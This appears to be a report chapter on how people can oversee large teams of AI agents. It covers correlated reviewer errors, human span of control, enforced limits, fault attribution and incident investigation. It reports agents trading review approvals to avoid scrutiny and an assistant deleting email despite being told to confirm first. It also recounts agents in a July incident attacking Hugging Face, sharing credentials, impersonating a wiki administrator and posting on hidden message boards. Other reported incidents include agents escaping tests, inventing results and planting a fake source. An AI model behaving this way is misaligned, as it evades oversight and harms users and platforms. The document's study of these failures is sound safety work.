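One precaution is to have several agents check each other's work. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of faults will get past all three.

Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training of the model they all run. Each checker misses 10% of faults, so all three miss the same 3% because of that gap. They all miss about another 0.04% by chance. Out of 10,000 faults, about 304 get past all three checkers, compared with 10 if their errors are independent.

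Adding more copies would hardly help, because even a hundred would miss the 3% of faults that none of them can detect. Replacing one of the three with a checker that also misses 10% of faults, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share that gets through to about 0.35%. A different checker can therefore help more than any number of extra copies, even if it is no better on its own.

Real models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. (A correlation of 0 would mean no connection, and 1 would mean that they always made errors together.) If n judges have an average correlation r, they provide about as much information as

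n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For these ten judges, that is about 3.5. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 4.6.

Voting does not solve this problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others often outvoted it, much as the teams in Pappu and colleagues' experiments failed to follow their experts.

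Using models from different companies should help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. It also found that more accurate models share more errors. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Some mistakes are hard for any model to catch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review code written by other agents or by copies of themselves. Each program had a correct version and a wrong one. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions, and strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct versions. Depending on the model, reviewers judged both versions correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. They might have done better with more information about what each program was for.

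Shared weaknesses affect how agents behave as well as how they review work. Anderson warns that a single feature of a shared workplace, such as a company's code, could make large numbers of copies misbehave at once. He also cites a study of harmful ideas spreading between agents. The study found the risk easy to reduce at present, but he suspects that realistic versions of it are hard to simulate.

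### When a group is safer than its members

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It proposes requiring approval for a change from several independent agents, preferably using different models, and allowing reviewers to say "I don't know". It concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author may share its blind spots.

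Even a copy of the same agent can be a useful reviewer if it starts in a new session. An agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation can still see its earlier reasoning, and tends to approve what it wrote. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviews were better in a new session that contained only the finished work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had only 52.2% of their findings in common, so nearly half came from just one of the reviews.

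How much a review helps also depends on which model wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that reviewing Claude Opus 4.7's code achieved little because the model had caught most of its own errors beforehand. GPT-5.5 left more errors for a reviewer to find. Some reviewers also introduced faults into correct programs, so a review is most useful when the code is likely to contain mistakes and a reliable test can check the corrections.

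Honest agents can stop bad conduct from spreading if they speak up early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheat in the file led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest teammate, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. These warnings worked because nobody had accepted the cheat yet. In another experiment where agents received a warning, 82% cheated if the cheat was already labeled as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. Warnings also worked much better as messages in the team's chat than as notes beside the code.

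Specialists can make a team safer if one of them is responsible for the whole result and the others have to listen to that agent. Anthropic reports that some teams in its study found solutions that scored high on ethics and moderately on business, which a company might well prefer. A team that explores more options can find both better and worse compromises, so the outcome depends on how it chooses among them.

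Whether a refusal stops harmful work also depends on the team's rules. Suppose each of five agents independently has a 20% chance of refusing a harmful request. If one refusal is enough to stop the work, the team will stop it 67% of the time, which makes it much safer than a single agent. If the others can carry on without the agents that refuse, as they did in the consultancy, the work will stop only when all five refuse, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. However, giving every agent a veto also blocks more harmless work. If each agent wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, the team will block almost 10% of them.

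## How people can supervise many agents at once

An agent's warning does little good if the person who should act on it is busy with another agent. A supervisor's attention is limited, and buying more computation doesn't increase it. Researchers who study how people control robots have measured this limit.

### How far one person's attention goes

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated how many robots one person can keep at work. The estimate depends on how long a robot can safely work without attention (the neglect time) and how long the person spends on each check (the interaction time):

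number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 4 minutes, one person can manage 20 / 4 + 1 = 6 agents. The person checks the other five during those 20 minutes and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. This number, called the fan-out, is used to estimate the span of control, which is the number of agents one person can supervise effectively.

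This leaves the supervisor no spare time. In practice, two agents may need help at once, and the supervisor has to remember what each was doing. If remembering takes 2 minutes, every check lasts 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 4. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added such delays to a simulation of drone operators. The estimated number of drones one person could manage fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

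Tests with people point to similar limits. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots and control their cameras to search for disaster victims. People did better with 8 robots than with 4, but worse with 12.

The formula also treats the agents as independent, but members of a team affect one another. On the first evening of the July incident, OpenAI's agents posted about 130 messages every 20 minutes. A supervisor returning to one of those agents would have had to find out what it had done and what the others had told it. One agent's mistake could also have spread to many others before the next check. Communication between agents can therefore shorten the neglect time and lengthen the interaction time, and both changes reduce the number of agents one person can manage.

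### Commanding a group as one unit

People can direct far more robots if they don't steer each one. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who directed groups of robots in DARPA's OFFSET trials. They used wearable sensors to estimate the commander's workload. The workload often rose above their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions with more than 100 vehicles.

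Ordering forty robots to surround a building takes no longer than ordering four, so interaction time hardly grows with the size of the group. Teams of software agents can work the same way. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes building a program with seven agents, one of which coordinated the others. The work took 78 hours, and he spent 20 to 24 hours of his own time on it. If all seven agents ran throughout, that was roughly one hour of his attention for every 25 hours of theirs. These are one developer's figures for his own project, and they don't measure how many mistakes he missed.

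One person can supervise many agents by seeing less of what each one does. Suppose 100 robots each search one building, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting that its building is empty. The commander's map shows 100 searched buildings, but there is a 63% chance that at least one report is wrong. If exactly one is wrong and the commander sends people to check ten buildings at random, they have only a 10% chance of finding the error. An orchestrator's summary has the same weakness because it may leave out the detail that would have made the supervisor suspicious.

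A useful display would therefore draw attention to the robots whose reports are least reliable, such as one whose camera had a poor view. This helps only when the robot can detect the problem, because a robot with an undetected camera fault would look like all the others on the display.

### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can supervise agents by approving each action, by watching with the power to stop them, or by setting limits in advance. Many systems combine these methods. In October, GitLab, which runs a software development platform, held a hackathon that asked developers to decide how much control to give their agents. The winning projects were demonstrations, and their developers made very different choices.

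In one project, agents investigate whether a company has run hijacked software. A person approves the scope of the investigation, then the plan for containing the damage, and finally closes the case. Another project corrects errors in software that calculates welfare benefits. Agents propose a repair, and once a person accepts it, an ordinary program recalculates past decisions. In a demonstration, the recalculation found 413 underpaid households. In a third project, four agents fixed a fault in a pharmacy app and released the repair in less than 19 minutes without human involvement, relying on automatic checks the developer had set up beforehand.

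A person who approves each action can prevent mistakes, but the agents have to wait. When they produce work faster than people can read it, the supervisor must either let the queue grow or read less carefully. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes this problem at Transformers, the company's open-source library of AI models. By March 2026, the library was receiving more proposed changes a day than a human team could review, most of them from coding agents. A maintainer wrote, "I think we need to do something drastic." These agents generally worked for different people rather than as a team, but a large team would create the same queue for its supervisor.

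Users may also stop approving each action as they become more confident. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work and interrupting it.

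A supervisor can keep approvals manageable, and spend more time on each, by reserving them for important decisions. One of GitLab's winning projects updates old software and asks a person only when an update would change how the program behaves. The supervisor then has to trust the agents to recognise such changes. Each approval also matters more. In the benefits project, a single approval affects every past case, so a mistake in the repair could produce hundreds of wrong payments.

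Watching the agents avoids the wait, but the supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it and stop it before it does much damage. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes how this failed with a single agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told the assistant OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her email anyway. She noticed at once but could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

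With more agents, even a quick reaction can come too late. If an agent acts every 5 seconds and a person needs a minute to respond, one agent will take 12 actions in that time and a hundred will take 1,200. In the July attack, agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is nearly 300 an hour. OpenAI did not detect the activity until days after the attack ended.

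A person can notice a problem and still be unable to keep up with it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, describes an example in a post republished by eChai Ventures. In May, OpenAI agents had started another message board on an obscure German wiki, where researchers later found about 18,000 messages. The wiki's maintainer noticed and was deleting about 100 pages a day, but the agents were creating about 400.

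Limits set in advance work however fast the agents act, and they need no attention while the agents stay within them. But someone has to foresee what might go wrong. Military commanders face this difficulty when a group of drones stays within its approved area and time but the situation there changes. A limit on each agent may also fail to restrain the group. If a thousand agents may each spend $100 without asking, the company has allowed them to spend $100,000 in total.

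A limit also holds more firmly when something other than the agent enforces it. Yue had instructed the agent to ask for her confirmation, but it could fail to follow that instruction. A mail server that required confirmation from her phone to delete more than ten messages would have stopped the agent even if it didn't follow the instruction.

### Nine days with a team of DeepSeek agents

Hugging Face tested such rules in an experiment it reported in November 2026. A large team of agents running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek built a chatbot over nine days. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes into the project.

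That is 13 or 14 messages a minute and a merged change about every 90 seconds, day and night. At ten minutes per change, reviewing them all would have taken over 1,400 hours. Keeping up would have required about 20 people working eight hours a day, not counting time to read the messages. Having people approve every change would therefore have defeated much of the purpose of using agents.

Agents broke limits less often when the server enforced them than when the limits were given only as instructions. A server can reject any change that lacks an approval, whatever the agent's reason for skipping review. An instruction is only one part of the agent's context window, and other text there, such as messages from teammates pushing to move on, can lead the agent to disregard it.

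But a server can enforce only what it can check. The agents needed reviews to merge their changes, and some traded approvals, which let each agent's work go ahead without real scrutiny. The server could confirm that another agent had approved a change, but not that the agent had looked for faults.

The project shows that counting approvals is a poor measure of how well a team checks its work, but one project with one company's models can't show how often other teams would trade approvals. A supervisor could make trading harder by having the server choose reviewers at random, so that an agent would not know whose approval it might need later. The server could also look for pairs of agents that approve nearly all of each other's changes. Reviewers could still be careless, so the supervisor would also have to test them, for example by submitting changes with known faults and counting how many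 they reject.

People could also inspect a random sample of the changes. If one change in fifty had a serious fault, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty change. Inspecting the sample would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per change. But 170 out of 8,500 changes would have serious faults, and the sample would contain only two of them on average. The supervisor could learn from the sample that the reviews were not working, but the team would still have to find the other faults.

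### Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a fault causes harm, a supervisor needs to find its source. The last agent to handle the work may have had little to do with it. In the online shop's chain of specialists, for example, the planner misread the complaints and the other agents then did their jobs correctly. Replacing the reviewer, which approved the useless repair, would not stop the planner from making the same mistake again.

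In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failures from 127 agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Specialists marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In the shop, the decisive error would be the planner's diagnosis.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Models were better at finding the agent when given the whole record at once, and better at finding the step when they went through the record one step at a time.

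*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) presents a better way to find the step where a team of agents went wrong. A model infers why an agent acted as it did, proposes a correction and predicts whether the team would then have succeeded. This method found the right step in 47% of failures by teams that software had designed and 29% of failures by teams that people had designed, compared with 17% and 12% for an older method. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor who relied on this method would have corrected the wrong step more than half the time.

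A more direct test is to correct the suspected step and run the team again. But agents don't behave identically every time, so if a team already succeeds in half its attempts, one success after the correction proves very little. The supervisor might need 20 runs with the correction and 20 without it, which would cost 40 times as much as the original task. This may be worthwhile for a serious failure but not for every faulty change.

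Some failures also have no decisive error in this sense. Suppose one agent writes a repair that fails when the bank is slow, and another independently breaks the page where customers enter their card numbers. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the shop unable to take payments properly. Traded approvals make the question harder too, because the author made the mistake, the reviewer let it through, and their arrangement made careful review less likely.

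In the records of the July incident, Wijk and colleagues could usually tell which agent had written a message, but they were much less sure of the agents' motives. They relied on AI agents to read the records because they considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports.

### What each safeguard would catch

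Limiting the size of teams is the simplest proposal. With ten agents or fewer, one person has a reasonable chance of following the work, which is why Davenport wants to ban large swarms. If λ is 0.5, a team of 100 is about three times as fast as a team of ten, so a cap of ten would slow urgent work considerably. The loss may be small on tasks where most of the benefit comes from the first ten agents, as in the tests of Claude Opus 5.5. A cap also wouldn't stop agents from finding each other without permission, as those in July did.

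Separate permissions reduce the damage that one agent can do. In the shop, the agent that reads payment records could not change them, and the one that writes a repair could not release it, so no single confused agent could put a bad repair into use. The protection weakens if agents share their access, as the July agents did when they posted working credentials on their board. Permissions also take time to set up, and if they are too strict, agents will keep asking people for exceptions, which uses up the attention the permissions were meant to save.

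A system can enforce each agent's permissions only if it can identify which agent is acting. Each agent could sign its actions with its own key, so that the server could record which agent did what and withdraw one agent's access without stopping the rest. Signatures would also catch impostors. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that agents on the German wiki had pretended to be its administrator. Traded approvals would be easier to spot too. Signatures would not show whether an agent had acted sensibly or which teammate had persuaded it, and they help only if others check them, which one of the July agents failed to do.

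A shared stop would halt every member of a team at once, including any agents the members had started. Yue's experience shows why it has to work from wherever the supervisor is and why people should test it before they need it. It would be most useful when a supervisor can see that something is wrong but doesn't yet know which agent is responsible. The harm a stop could do depends on what the agents are doing. Stopping the shop's agents halfway through a repair might leave customers unable to pay, and a drone can't simply stop in mid-air. Each agent therefore needs a safe way to finish or undo its current step. Supervisors also have to be willing to use the control. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed suspicious activity in June but let the test continue.

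Reviewers built on different models would catch some of the mistakes that copies of one model share, but running a second model costs more, and these reviewers would sometimes reject good work. If they wrongly rejected 5% of 8,500 sound changes, a person spending ten minutes on each of the 425 disputes would need about 71 hours. That is far less time than reviewing everything would take, but still almost two working weeks for a project that took nine days. Agents built on different models could also still trade approvals, unless the reviewer had nothing to gain from approving.

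For a large software team, giving each agent its own permissions and identity is probably the best first step, because these controls work at the agents' speed and make later checks easier. People can then spend their time on decisions that are hard to reverse and on checking samples of the remaining work. Limiting the team's size makes more sense where one mistake could do serious harm and speed matters little.

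### Learning from incidents

People can improve safeguards only if they find out how earlier ones failed. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had broken out of test environments, gained access they should not have had, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. A shared record like this can show that a failure that looks like an odd accident at one company is also happening at others.

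Companies can still decide how much to tell the public. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the July attack as it did. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to work at Anthropic, wants companies to report incidents more openly and says that some have not become public. His remarks appear in Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian report based on a Science Focus article. The report also says that OpenAI has since published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing its models' misbehaviour. One example is an agent that could not find a source for its answer, so it put a file on the internet and planned to cite it as evidence.

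Reporting incidents takes staff time and can expose security weaknesses before a company has fixed them. It can also make a careful company look worse than one that never searches its records. Incident counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many agents a company runs and how closely it watches them.

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents cooperated or deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, asking, for example, whether particular training runs had rewarded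 similar behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would fix that cause or only the latest example.

This requires much more access than a company normally gives outsiders. Investigators would need complete records, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the same models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. METR suggests that retraining a model without parts of that data could help show what caused the behaviour, though this would be expensive for a large model. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and proposes quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

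METR and Redwood's own six-day investigation fell well short of this standard. CBS News reports that it did not cover the agents' attacks on OpenAI's internal networks, which happened outside the period the investigators' data covered. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of those attacks. A root-cause investigation would not have prevented the first incident, but it might stop a company from training the same tendency into its next model.

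Outsiders may get better access in future. Anthropic has brought in METR to help it understand incidents involving its models, according to CBS News. By December 2026, OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi. Evaluators who are already there when something goes wrong could ask for records before the company deletes them and for models before it retires them. The terms of their access will determine whether they can also publish what the company would rather keep quiet.

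Supervisors will still have too much to read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, had no strong reason to think the AI agents helping him were sabotaging the work, but Mother Jones reports that he doubts this will remain true of future models. Using models from another company would reduce the risk, though some companies' safeguards interfere with the work. According to Wolf, the researchers who found the German message board used Kimi K3, an open model, because closed models had refused to help with parts of their investigation.
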